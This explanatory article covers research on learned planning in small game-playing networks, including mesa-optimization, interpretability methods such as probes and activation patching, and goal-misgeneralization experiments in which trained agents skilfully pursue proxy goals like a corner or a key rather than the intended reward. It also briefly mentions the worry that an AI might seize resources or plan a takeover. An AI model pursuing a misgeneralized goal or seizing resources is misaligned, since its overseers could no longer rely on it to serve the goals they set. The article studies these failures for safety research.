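# Why small game-playing networks became model organisms for studying learned planning

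## What it means for a network to plan, and how researchers test for it

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means choosing an action by working out its consequences. A traditional chess program plans because its programmers wrote a procedure that tries out moves, then the replies to those moves, and so on. A neural network starts with no such procedure. Training adjusts its weights, a large set of numbers, until its outputs score well. Yet some trained networks play chess or solve puzzles at a level that seems to require foresight. Training may have built a planning procedure inside them, or they may only have learned a very large number of good rules of thumb.

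Since 2019, researchers who want to know which it is have mostly studied small networks that play or solve games: mazes, Othello, Go, chess and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They use these networks as model organisms. The phrase comes from biology, where fruit flies stand in for animals that are harder to study, and here it means a small system that researchers examine closely in the hope that the lessons hold for larger ones. (Some AI safety researchers use the same phrase for a language model that they deliberately train to misbehave, which is something else.)

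### A fork in a maze

A network moves a token through a maze, one square at a time, toward an exit in the top right corner. The token has reached a fork. The right branch leads toward the exit but stops at a wall after four squares. The left branch leads away at first, then bends round and reaches the exit after twelve squares.

A heuristic is a rule that picks an action from features of the present state without considering later steps. The heuristic "take the branch that points toward the exit" fails at this fork, but training on thousands of mazes can produce better ones. For example, a rule against entering short corridors that visibly end in a wall picks the right branch here, still without considering later steps.

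Look-ahead means using information about future moves to choose the present one. In a maze where a token is at a fork, with the exit down the left branch and a wall at the end of the right, a network with look-ahead would already represent a sequence of moves to the exit, beginning "left, up, up, right", and would move left because of it. Such a sequence of future actions, represented inside the network, is a plan. Search also requires the network to generate several candidate plans, evaluate their outcomes and choose the best. In the maze, it would follow the right branch to the wall and the left branch to the exit before choosing the left.

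All of these can produce the same step to the left, which makes the subject hard. Someone watching the token can learn a little by trying other mazes, since a rule based on how dead ends look should fail on an oddly shaped one. But a large enough collection of heuristics can handle many odd shapes.

The difference between look-ahead and search also matters in practice. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested for look-ahead along a single line of play and said they had not tested whether the network compares several lines. Cruz (2025) later reported evidence in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the same network considers more than one line.

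### An objective inside the network

Much of the interest in learned planning goes back to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Training is an optimizer in this sense because it searches through possible weights. If the trained network is also an optimizer, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is Greek for "below") and calls the objective it uses to score its options the mesa-objective.

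The definition depends on what happens inside a system, not on how purposeful its behaviour looks. "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in the bottle but runs no search. The search was done by the person who considered possible designs for the cap. A network full of heuristics can likewise perform well without running a search.

An objective represented inside a network, called a mesa-objective, is a concern because programmers don't write it. They write the training objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever training happened to find that scored well on the training data. Once training stops, the network's actions depend on the mesa-objective alone. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which the reward is for reaching a door and every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn exactly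 the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the trained agent may navigate skilfully to the red objects. That would be a much bigger problem than an agent that got confused in the new maze, because the agent would still be skilled but would use its skill to pursue the wrong goal.

They also gave a reason to expect mesa-optimizers, in the form of a toy model. Suppose an environment comes in $N$ different instances, each of which needs its own policy. Training has $P$ bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit means cutting the remaining options in half. Building a network that can do $x$ bits of search for itself, each time it runs, costs $f(x)$ of those bits. The rest goes into tuning heuristics and has to be spread over all the instances, so each instance gets

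$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

and training should favour the $x$ that makes this largest. One more bit of run-time search is worth building as long as it costs fewer than $N$ bits to build. So the more varied the environment, the stronger the pull toward search. The assumption doing most of the work is that nothing learned on one instance helps with another, which is far too pessimistic about heuristics in most games (a knight fork is a knight fork in thousands of positions). Hubinger and colleagues themselves say that the model makes questionable simplifications.

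They also acknowledged two problems that later work has had to deal with. First, nobody has a general and precise definition of "optimizer", so it would be hard to tell whether a given network is one. Second, they explain in a footnote that they fear coherent but unsafe objectives. They assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but they are not sure that it is either necessary or sufficient.

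### Definitions an experiment can use

An "explicitly represented objective" is difficult to look for in a few million numbers, so experimenters have mostly tested for something easier to check. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They needed a loose definition because older ones assume that the agent has a model of its environment, and a model-free agent learns from reward without a built-in model. Their definition lets the agent predict consequences by any method and doesn't require it to represent an objective.

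Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, split the question in two. They say that a network *causally represents* a plan if a simple model $m$ can read the plan off the network and the network also acts on it. Write $z_t$ for the network's activations now (the numbers it computes on its way from input to output), $s_k$ for a hypothetical later state, and $a_k$ for the action the network will take there. Then the requirement is

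$$a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k)$$

and it must keep holding when researchers edit $z_t$. In the maze, this means that someone can point to a square further along and read from the present activations which way the token will leave it. If they then edit the activations so that the reading changes from "up" to "left", the token must go left when it gets there. Search is a separate matter for them, and requires competing plans (partial ones will do), an evaluation of each, and a selection.

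Researchers have reached different conclusions about whether one network design meets these definitions. Two groups studied a small recurrent network that plays Sokoban ("recurrent" means that it carries information over from one step to the next). Bush and colleagues concluded that their copy plans, although their evidence that it evaluates plans is a set of examples in which the decoded route changes after running into trouble. Taufeeque and colleagues found a causally represented plan in theirs but concluded, with low confidence, that it does not search. They had looked for a representation of how good each plan was and had not found one, so by their reading the network had a plan but did not meet the 2019 definition. A year later, in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a different method on the same network, examining its weights, and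 called it a mesa-optimizer.

### From behaviour to weights

Behaviour is the weakest kind of evidence that a network plans. The behaviour researchers find most suggestive is improvement with extra computation. If a network solves more puzzles when it has to wait a few steps before its first move, it may be using the time to plan. Six waiting steps raise the Sokoban network's success rate by 4.7%.

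Bush and colleagues point out that complicated heuristics might produce the same effect. In the maze, for example, a rule could mark any square with walls on three sides as blocked, treat blocked squares as walls, and repeat. Each round shortens the dead end by one square, so a network running this rule would have no more information about which way to go at the fork after one round, but would choose correctly after four. Its choices would improve with more computation, even though it never represents a sequence of future moves.

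A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some quantity from a network's activations, for instance which way the token will leave a given square ten moves from now. If the probe does well on new examples, the activations contain that information. Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful one could work out the answer itself, and they also use baselines to check for this. Bush and colleagues also trained probes on the raw board, and those did far worse. Jenner and colleagues also trained theirs on a chess network with random weights, where accuracy was 15%, compared with 92% on the trained network.

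Such baselines don't show that the network *uses* what the probe reads. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that models encode properties their task does not require, and that a probe could recover such a property well above chance even when its values were random noise. In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues had a probe that predicted the player's future movements fairly well, with an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) of 72 out of 100. But editing the activations along the directions the probe had found changed the player's action as intended only 7% of the time. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer activations that influenced the answer although a probe could barely read the count from them, and last-layer activations that a probe could read the count from but that had little influence on the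 answer.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain one way this happens. In a linear regression, the weight that the probe puts on a given direction of activation space (strictly, on a principal component) is

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance} + \lambda/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, a direction along which the activations hardly vary can get an enormous weight from a tiny, meaningless covariance. They tested this on a toy transformer (the type of network behind language models) for which they could list every possible input, so that overfitting to a sample was not the explanation. The probe without a penalty read the target about 40 times more accurately than the one with a well-chosen penalty. When they used the two probes to edit the activations, the more accurate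 one missed the correct output by about 100 times as much. Anyone who had picked the probe by its accuracy would have picked the wrong one.

The remedy is a causal intervention: change the activations and see whether behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts. Activation patching does this by copying. Take two mazes that are identical except that in one of them an extra wall closes the left branch. Run the network on both. Then run it again on the open maze, but at one chosen place overwrite its activations with those from the closed maze, and let the rest of the computation carry on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the effect as

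$$M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{\text{patched}}))$$

where $f$ is the network, $x$ the input and $M$ some score of the output, such as the probability of going left. If the score collapses, the overwritten activations carried information that the choice depended on. If they belong to a square far down the left branch, that begins to look like look-ahead. A lot hangs on the choice of the second input. Jenner and colleagues picked small changes to the chessboard that altered the strong network's preferred move and barely affected a weaker network, on the theory that shallow heuristics would overlook them.

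Steering works by addition. Researchers find a direction in activation space that corresponds to some behaviour, often by averaging the activations in cases with the behaviour and subtracting the average in cases without it, and add a multiple of that direction while the network runs:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Researchers can test a probe by using its learned direction as $v$. If adding the "leave this square upward" direction makes the token go up when it reaches that square several moves later, the network was using what the probe read.

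Intervention results can be hard to interpret. An intervention may have no effect because the network holds the same information in a second place. If it does have an effect, Barez and colleagues warn, it may have worked through a route that the network does not normally use. Too strong an intervention simply breaks the network (Taufeeque and colleagues saw random moves at high strengths). Even a successful intervention on a plan does not show where the plan came from, so it cannot distinguish search from a very good guess. The conclusions may also depend on which inputs the researchers tried. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that the chess network solves, because nobody knows what plan to look for in the others. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated their tests on puzzles outside that group and argues that learned priors can override the network's look-ahead, in which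 case the mechanism is present but does not determine the move.

Reverse-engineering the weights provides the strongest evidence but takes by far the most work. Unlike activations, the weights are the same for every input, so an account of how they work covers positions nobody has tried. Taufeeque and colleagues were able to study the Sokoban network this way without probes. They found single channels whose activity at a square represents pushing the box in a particular direction from there, and weights that extend such a path square by square. Editing the channels for the player's own movement could force a different move 53% of the time, compared with 21% for the earlier probe. They concluded that the probes had been mixing the channels that matter with others that only correlate with them.

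Even so, their account is partial, because 21 of the 96 channels have no label. They call the strength of activity along a path the network's learned value function, and it helps decide between competing routes. Training penalized the agent for every step, but this quantity does not record how long a route is. Short routes tend to win because they connect box and target sooner. Whether that amounts to an "explicitly represented" objective depends on how one reads the 2019 definition, so further work on the weights will not settle it.

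## Why researchers chose games

Taufeeque and colleagues could label more than three quarters of a network's channels partly because the network is small and the rules of Sokoban fit in a paragraph. Researchers chose games for similar reasons long before anyone trained a neural network to play one well. At least one pioneer came to think his field had wasted the opportunity games offered.

### The fruit fly of artificial intelligence

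Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) was the first article on how to program a computer to play chess. Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, conceded that the problem was perhaps of no practical importance. He hoped that solving it would "act as a wedge" for other problems, including routing telephone calls, translating between languages and orchestrating a melody.

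Claude Shannon gave four reasons for starting with chess. First, its moves and goal are sharply defined. Second, it is neither trivial nor too difficult. Third, people generally believe that playing chess well takes thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to accept that machines can think or to narrow their definition of thinking. Fourth, a board made of separate squares suits a digital computer. Only the third reason explains why the result would matter, since the others are about convenience.

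Shannon's program would choose its moves by search. It tries each legal move $i$, then each reply $j$, and gives every resulting position $P_{ij}$ a score $f(P_{ij})$, based on things like the pieces left on the board (nine points for a queen, five for a rook). Then it picks the move whose worst outcome is best:

$$\max_i \min_j f(P_{ij})$$

In one of Shannon's examples, White has three possible moves, and Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6. White therefore plays the move that leads to +1. Programmers call this procedure minimax. It can look further ahead by alternating more maxima and minima, but it can't look to the end of the game. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position and 40 moves for each side, there are roughly $10^{120}$ lines of play, and a machine that checked one every microsecond would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its opening move.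 A program therefore has to stop early, either by examining every line to a fixed depth, which Shannon called type A, or by following a few promising lines further, which he called type B.

The comparison with fruit flies came from Alexander Kronrod, a mathematician in Moscow whose institute ran a chess program on a computer that its physicists wanted for themselves. In 1965 or 1966 (John McCarthy's accounts differ), Kronrod called chess the Drosophila of artificial intelligence. McCarthy, an AI pioneer whose side played a match against Kronrod's by telegraph, recalled in *The Fruitfly on the Fly* (1989) that Kronrod may have said this to defend himself against the physicists. According to Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, Kronrod eventually lost the directorship because of complaints about wasted computer time.

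In *Skill in Chess* (1973), Simon and Chase wrote that psychology needs standard tasks around which knowledge can accumulate, just as genetics needs Drosophila. They were studying people, and a computer program was one way to state a theory about how chess players think.

McCarthy used the fruit fly to defend basic research when people kept urging him to work on something useful. He imagined someone telling the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan in 1910 to breed elephants instead of fruit flies because elephants are far more useful. Morgan could have answered that flies produce a new generation in two weeks, fit in a bottle by the thousands and are cheap to feed.

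But McCarthy also thought chess had failed in the role. He said the people who wrote chess programs were sportsmen or businessmen, who had little reason to publish how their programs worked. As an example of what researchers had missed, he used an endgame from Hans Berliner's 1974 thesis, in which White wins by walking the king around a group of pawns and capturing one of them. Berliner thought a program searching five moves deep (counting each side's moves separately) would miss the idea. In 1989 McCarthy asked several entrants at the world computer chess championship to try the position, and every program solved it by brute force in three to twenty seconds. He argued that a human player solves it by noticing that Black's king has to stay within a certain set of eight squares to stop another pawn, so its exact moves don't matter. If White's king starts further away, the win takes a human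 more moves but is no harder to find. The programs had found the right move, but nobody had learned anything about that kind of reasoning from them.

According to Ensmenger, a historian of computing, chess suited researchers because its players had already developed many of the tools that research needed. Early researchers also tried checkers, Nim and Go, which had clear rules too. But chess players had a notation that turned games into data, and programmers could test new versions against recorded games and puzzles. Numerical ratings and regular tournaments made progress easy to show. Type A search did well under these conditions. It was easy to write (one version from 1976 fitted into 1,024 bytes) and hard to break by tinkering, and it got stronger with every faster computer. Shannon had expected such a program to be slow and weak, and preferred type B, but he had worked out type A in detail.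 After a type A program won the first national computer championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely abandoned type B.

In Ensmenger's view, computer chess had produced very strong programs but little theory, and its main method was of limited use elsewhere. In 1958 Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell had wanted programs that made good moves for the right reasons, which to them meant human reasons. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, while studies of human players suggested that they rarely thought more than a move or two ahead. In a 1997 review that Ensmenger quotes, McCarthy compared computer chess to geneticists spending their time breeding flies for racing, with the result that "mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

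Ensmenger blames the tournaments and minimax more than chess itself. He is convincing about the tournaments, because the list of winning programs and the complaints of people who were there both support him. It is harder to show that AI missed out on better research as a result, since nobody can test what would have happened if researchers in the 1960s had worked on Go instead.

Neural networks gave chess a second use in research. Nobody wrote down how these networks choose their moves, so interpretability researchers try to work it out. They gain nothing by making the network stronger, so they are less tempted to pursue playing strength instead of understanding, though games can distort their conclusions in other ways. Newell and Simon's question about the reasons for a move is open again, this time about the machine. In 2018, after DeepMind's AlphaZero had taught itself to play, Kasparov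 wrote that chess still had a role as a "laboratory of cognition".

### How the fruit fly got into the laboratory

Ensmenger's argument draws on the historian Robert Kohler, who studied how the real fruit fly became a standard laboratory organism. In *Moral Economy, Material Culture, and Community in Drosophila Genetics*, Kohler (1999) says that Morgan took up the fly for reasons other than its advantages for genetics. The fly does breed quickly and have up to a thousand offspring, which is ideal for genetics, and biology students learn that this is why Morgan brought it into his laboratory.

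By 1910, flies had been in laboratories for about a decade. Kohler thinks this was mainly because they suited student projects: they were plentiful in autumn, stayed active through the winter and were easy to replace when a beginner killed them. For the same reason, they had little standing as research animals. Morgan was using them in an experiment on evolution, which happened to need so many flies that rare mutants began to turn up, including one with white eyes. He realized only then how good the animal was for genetics.

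Even so, wild flies carried so much hidden variation that early experiments seldom gave the results Mendel's theory predicted. Over about ten years, Morgan's group, chiefly his student Calvin Bridges, assembled stocks whose chromosomes gave clean results. The group also mailed mutant flies free to any qualified researcher who asked, and in return expected the same generosity and an account of what the recipient planned to do with them. Kohler credits this exchange with making the fly a standard laboratory organism.

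Flies were convenient to study, but the work on them covered a narrower subject. The fly group mapped genes on chromosomes and set aside how an embryo develops or a species evolves. Many biologists at the time thought the convenience didn't justify leaving out those questions.

### What researchers want from a game

Researchers who study learned planning give reasons much like Shannon's for choosing games, but they also want to know what to look for before they examine a network's internals.

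Jenner and colleagues call chess "a good compromise between realism and practicality" compared with the most advanced language models. Chess is practical partly because people have been writing chess engines by hand for decades, so researchers know what kinds of reasoning a chess network might contain. The public puzzle collection on the website Lichess also gives the one winning move for each position and the best continuation for both sides. Training a probe to predict the move after next requires thousands of positions labeled with that move, and Jenner and colleagues could start from 900,000 puzzles that already had these labels. It is hard to imagine a similar dataset of what a language model should be planning to write three paragraphs ahead.

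Leela Chess Zero is a more realistic subject than the networks in most earlier studies of learned algorithms, which researchers trained for the purpose on tasks that a single simple algorithm can solve. Its developers trained it to win at chess, so interpretability researchers did not build in any ability it has to look ahead. The network is also a manageable size, with 109 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about as many as the smallest version of the 2019 language model GPT-2. All the experiments together took about a day on a fast graphics processor. The network handles each of the 64 squares separately, much as a language model handles words, which gave the researchers a good guess about where to look for information about a particular square.

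Some researchers use Othello to test interpretability methods, whether or not they are interested in planning. OthelloGPT is a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the game, and Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, call it an ideal testbed. It is complicated enough to be interesting, and the rules of Othello give researchers something definite to look for inside it. They also released a tool that matches patterns in the game to the neurons that implement them, so that other researchers can check whether a new interpretability method finds the same structure.

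Mistakes in Sokoban can be permanent. A player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level impossible. Bush and colleagues give this as a reason why the game is hard and why researchers so often use it to study planning. They also cite a 1997 proof that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which means roughly that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Sokoban is also practical to study because what happens on a square depends on the squares next to it. Bush and colleagues could therefore guess that a network would store its plans square by square, which let them use probes with only 160 parameters, each applied to the activations for one square.

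In *Understanding Planning in Neural Networks*, a talk from early in FAR.AI's Sokoban project, Garriga-Alonso explained why he wanted to avoid both toy models and language models. He works at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, and was concerned that an AI with long-term goals might try to seize resources, because resources help with almost any goal. People had worried about this for a long time, he said, but had done very little experimental work on whether trained networks acquire such goals. He had begun with toy models that had rewards built into them, to see whether interpretability tools could find the rewards again. It was very easy to see how those models planned, and he came to think that they were unrealistic. He was not working on language models because "it seems hard to probe for their goals ... whatever ...".

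Nobody builds planning into a network trained on Sokoban, but it is clear what it means to solve a level. Hubinger and colleagues' maze with red doors has the same advantage, since an experimenter can move the red objects and see where the agent goes. Garriga-Alonso expected to find candidate plans inside the Sokoban network, each with an evaluation of how good it was, but his team's first study found a plan and no such evaluation.

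### Reasons that don't reach the introduction

No survey has asked researchers in this field why they work on games, so the evidence is mostly what they say in introductions and talks. Kohler's history of fruit fly research gives a reason to be cautious about such explanations: the fly's advantages were real, but Morgan had started using it for another purpose.

Erik Jenner, who had no interpretability experience before the chess project, later put rough percentages on his motives for it, though he asked readers not to take the numbers too seriously. About 35% was to practice explaining complicated algorithms at a high level without first working out what every small part does. About 10% was to get a simple but real model organism of learned search, and another 10% was to find out whether search arises naturally. Most of the remaining 45% was that the project seemed fun and interesting, along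 with things like learning new skills.

Jenner's project was prompted partly by a language model. He had heard that OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was strong at chess, perhaps strong enough to need some kind of internal search. He later learned that Leela's network was much stronger, which made it a better network in which to study the question. He began the project fairly convinced that any network so good at chess had to be doing something like search.

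Jenner was afterwards pleased with the science of the Leela project but thought it only mildly useful for AI safety. The worry in "Risks from Learned Optimization" is about networks that represent an objective explicitly. If an objective sits in one identifiable place, researchers might be able to read it or replace it. Jenner had never expected to find such an objective in Leela. He thought any search it does is probably specific to chess and mixed with many heuristics, and need not represent the aim of winning anywhere. He was also sceptical that a vague high-level description of a network would help with safety by itself. Probing directly for a dangerous part of a network may be easier.

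One reply to Jenner was that he was underrating his own result. If researchers could identify the future actions that make an AI's present action worthwhile, they might see that it was planning a takeover, even if it had no explicit objective for them to find. Jenner granted that explicit objectives might matter less than he had suggested, but he doubted that the chess methods would work for this. In chess, engines much stronger than the network can show why a move is good, so his team could collect positions where they had reason to believe they knew which line the network was considering. With an AI acting in the real world, there may be no case in which anyone knows for sure why it did something. His results also would not have shown whether Leela is trying to win or pursuing some other aim that usually goes along with winning, which is the chess version of the question that matters for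 safety. He was reasonably optimistic that much more work could answer that question for Leela.

Researchers choose chess because they can check their answers. This seems to be a problem for the whole approach, since they most need interpretability for questions whose answers they can't check.

### Levels, weights and code

Researchers working on Sokoban have had a shared set of levels since 2018, when Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind published Boxoban. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a recurrent network design that solved more levels when given extra computation time. Garriga-Alonso described his attempt to replicate that paper in a talk. In July 2024, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues reported in *Pacing Outside the Box* that the replication had worked. They released their networks and code, and invited other interpretability researchers to study these "model organisms"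 of planning. Their long-term aim was to detect mesa-optimizers automatically, work out their goals and change them.

Bush and colleagues followed in 2025 with the same design and levels. Garriga-Alonso co-wrote the paper, and Jenner commented on a draft. In June 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues returned to their own network and published a study of its weights. Over seven years, the work had moved from a large company to a nonprofit and then to a university group, and Garriga-Alonso took part in every step after the first.

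In 2024, FAR.AI released *Trained learned planners*, a public repository by Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave. It contains the main network, which has 1.29 million parameters, along with a smaller network and a non-recurrent one for comparison. It also includes the settings for each training run and the probes from the research. Researchers who use these files can skip two billion steps of training.

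Bush and colleagues trained their own network for 250 million steps and gave it a symbolic grid as input, whereas FAR.AI's network takes a small colour picture. The two groups shared the levels, the network design and a co-author. Kohler notes that flies of one species gave different results when they came from different places, and that the fly group spent years removing such differences. Nobody has done the same for the Sokoban networks. The two groups' disagreement about whether "it" searches could partly be because they are describing different networks. The 2025 study that called FAR.AI's network a mesa-optimizer shows that the method and the definition matter too.

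The chess researchers had to build more of their own tools. The puzzles and the network, Leela, were already public, but there was no good software for examining the network's inner workings, so Jenner's team spent a lot of time writing some. They published the code, and Jenner encouraged others to follow the many leads his team had not had time to pursue.

All this suits people without much money. Philanthropic foundations and fellowships paid for much of Bush and colleagues' work, and three of the five authors on Singh and colleagues' paper list themselves as "Independent". FAR.AI presented its first Sokoban results at an interpretability workshop, and some work never goes through a conference. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a paper on OthelloGPT, cites a post from the online forum LessWrong alongside conference papers.

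Low cost and free materials probably explain much of the reuse of games in research, but this is an inference. Researchers report their computing costs and thank their funders, but they don't say that they would have studied something else with a bigger budget. Free materials don't guarantee use either, and the site that hosts FAR.AI's networks doesn't track how often people download them. The Sokoban work began at DeepMind, which could have afforded far more expensive research, so low cost doesn't explain its origin.

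## Mazes: networks that might pursue the wrong goal

"Risks from Learned Optimization" described a hypothetical agent that learns to seek red objects when its programmers wanted it to reach doors, but nobody had trained one. In September 2019 the paper's first author, Evan Hubinger, proposed an experiment that might produce a similar agent. Researchers would train an agent on small mazes in which a green arrow marks the exit, then put it in a larger maze and move the arrow away from the exit. The agent might get lost, having learned only how to solve small mazes, or it might go to the exit, having learned what its trainers intended. Hubinger hoped to see a third result, in which the agent navigated the larger maze skillfully but went to the arrow.

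One reader liked the example because, on seeing the larger maze, they could not tell which behaviour Hubinger intended. The goal could have been to reach the arrow, which just happened to be at the exit in training. As with the red doors, a network earns the same reward in training whichever objective it pursues.

### Whether a wrong goal requires search

*Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019), a slightly earlier list of Hubinger's ideas, calls this problem objective unidentifiability, meaning that several simple objectives explain the reward equally well. For the maze experiment, he wanted a fairly natural environment with many such stand-ins for the reward, which he called proxies. He wrote that designers who deliberately build two rewards that never differ in training shouldn't be surprised when the agent learns the unintended one. But researchers need to know which proxies an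 agent might learn to design a test that separates them. Hubinger guessed that networks would favour proxies that are easy to pursue and simple to describe in terms of what the network sees, and he hoped the environment could test that too.

He also believed the network would have to search internally, because without search it would have no objective that could fail to carry over to a new maze.

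Rohin Shah, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, had drafted a similar proposal and disagreed with this part. He replied that heuristics can also carry over to new situations, and that researchers can infer an objective from an agent's behaviour without assuming that the network contains one. Shah also wanted a much more realistic setting, such as the video game Minecraft, to convince machine learning researchers. He saw less value in finding out which proxies networks favour, because he thought there are so many possible objectives that ordinary training will almost inevitably produce a wrong one.

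Within days Matthew Barnett proposed a maze in which an agent collects keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. In training, keys are scarce and chests are plentiful, so an agent that grabs every key will do well. In the test, keys are plentiful and chests are scarce. Barnett compared this to the human craving for calories, which were scarce when people evolved and no longer are. In the discussion, one commenter warned that an agent hoarding keys might be too simple to count as a mesa-optimizer. Another asked why that would matter, since the danger comes from an agent that stays skilled in new settings but pursues the wrong objective.

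### Cheese, coins and keys

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran versions of both proposals and added two tests of their own. They used Procgen, OpenAI's set of arcade-style games, which generates new levels automatically so that an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few. Procgen is very different from Minecraft, but other researchers already used it to measure how well agents generalize. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen.

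| Test | In training | Afterwards | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze I | Cheese in the top right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze II | A yellow diagonal line | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |
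| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end of the level | Coin anywhere | Ran to the right-hand end, usually missing the coin |

In Hubinger's example, the place is the goal and the visible marker is the proxy. Maze I reverses these roles by making the visible cheese the goal and the place the proxy.

In the basic version of Maze I, the cheese is always in the top right corner during training, which is the kind of built-in ambiguity Hubinger thought too easy. So Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere in a larger region at the top right. Going to the corner no longer always worked, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. A little variety helped far more in CoinRun, a running and jumping game, where putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. It's hard to predict from these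 results how much variety a new task would need.

What makes this a wrong goal, and not just a bad score, is that the agents kept their skill. Langosco and colleagues turn that into a definition by comparing two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$. Under one, the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward, though not necessarily the intended one. Under the other, it comes from what they call a device, an arbitrary rule that assigns actions to situations. Averaging over many possible rewards and many possible rules gives two probabilities. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little of the intended reward and yet

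$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

They could calculate this only in a small gridworld. There, a path that led reliably to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a path by a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when its starting point changed.

The calculation does not depend on what happens inside the network. A table listing a move for every square would count as an agent if those moves led efficiently to the corner. The paper therefore states that it does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization.

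One of its CoinRun results counts against the simplest picture of an agent with a single internal objective. The training method produces a policy, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the policy ran straight through it in all 114 episodes that got that far. If the policy had been choosing actions by the critic's estimates, it should have stopped at the wall or gone back.

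Maze II compared only one pair of objects. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same kind of choice on a much larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a blue ring, some on one object and some on one and then another. Afterwards they put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, for 276 different pairs. They then gave every object a score $s$ for each agent and modelled the choices as

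$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(s_A - s_B)$$

where $\sigma$ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Agents that chose at random, or that went for A over B, B over C and C over A, would not fit this formula. But scores fitted to some of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others.

Shape usually mattered more than colour in these choices, the opposite of what happened in Maze II. Brown and Young's result covers many more objects, but it varied by feature, with the cross shape mattering most and the colour black least. Maze II's one gem and one line were probably never enough to conclude that networks prefer colour. An agent retrained on a second object still tended to go for features of the first, and swapping the order of training could change its final choices considerably.

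Brown and Young could predict much of this from the training history with a model that tracks only a few variables. Shah had doubted that it was worth learning which wrong objectives networks pick up, but here at least they follow a pattern. The agents' choices are also coherent, and in 2019 Hubinger and colleagues had been unsure whether coherent objectives require search. But measurements of behaviour can't show whether these agents search.

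The corner maze has become a standard test. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a rebuilt version called Cheese in the Corner to test a training method intended to prevent the failure.

### Inside the mouse

Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 maze networks, each with the cheese confined to a top-right region of a different size. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined the activations of the network trained with a five-by-five-square region. Alexander Turner proposed and supervised the project. The network has 3.5 million parameters in 15 convolutional layers, which combine information from neighbouring parts of a picture. Its input shows the whole maze at once, and it has no memory. The agent appears in the game as a mouse.

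Videos of single runs were a noisy guide to the mouse's behaviour because the network chooses its moves partly at random. So the team ran the network once with the mouse in each open square and drew an arrow there. The arrow's horizontal part is the probability of moving right minus that of moving left, and its vertical part is the probability of moving up minus that of moving down. Together the arrows form a vector field, which shows where the mouse would tend to go from anywhere in the maze. In some mazes, the arrows led to the cheese only from nearby squares and otherwise led toward the top right. In others, they converged well short of the corner. The team had expected two goals, cheese and corner, and at first dismissed these cases as exceptions, which they later called a mistake.

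In about 5,000 mazes where this mouse had to choose at a fork between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. Mini and colleagues could predict the outcome with 82% accuracy from three distances, including the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. That distance helped predict the outcome even after they accounted for the number of steps. It would not help a program plan the shortest route to a reward, because the straight line passes through walls. Turner had predicted the effect before the project began, because he expected training to produce several drives triggered by different situations rather than a single objective.

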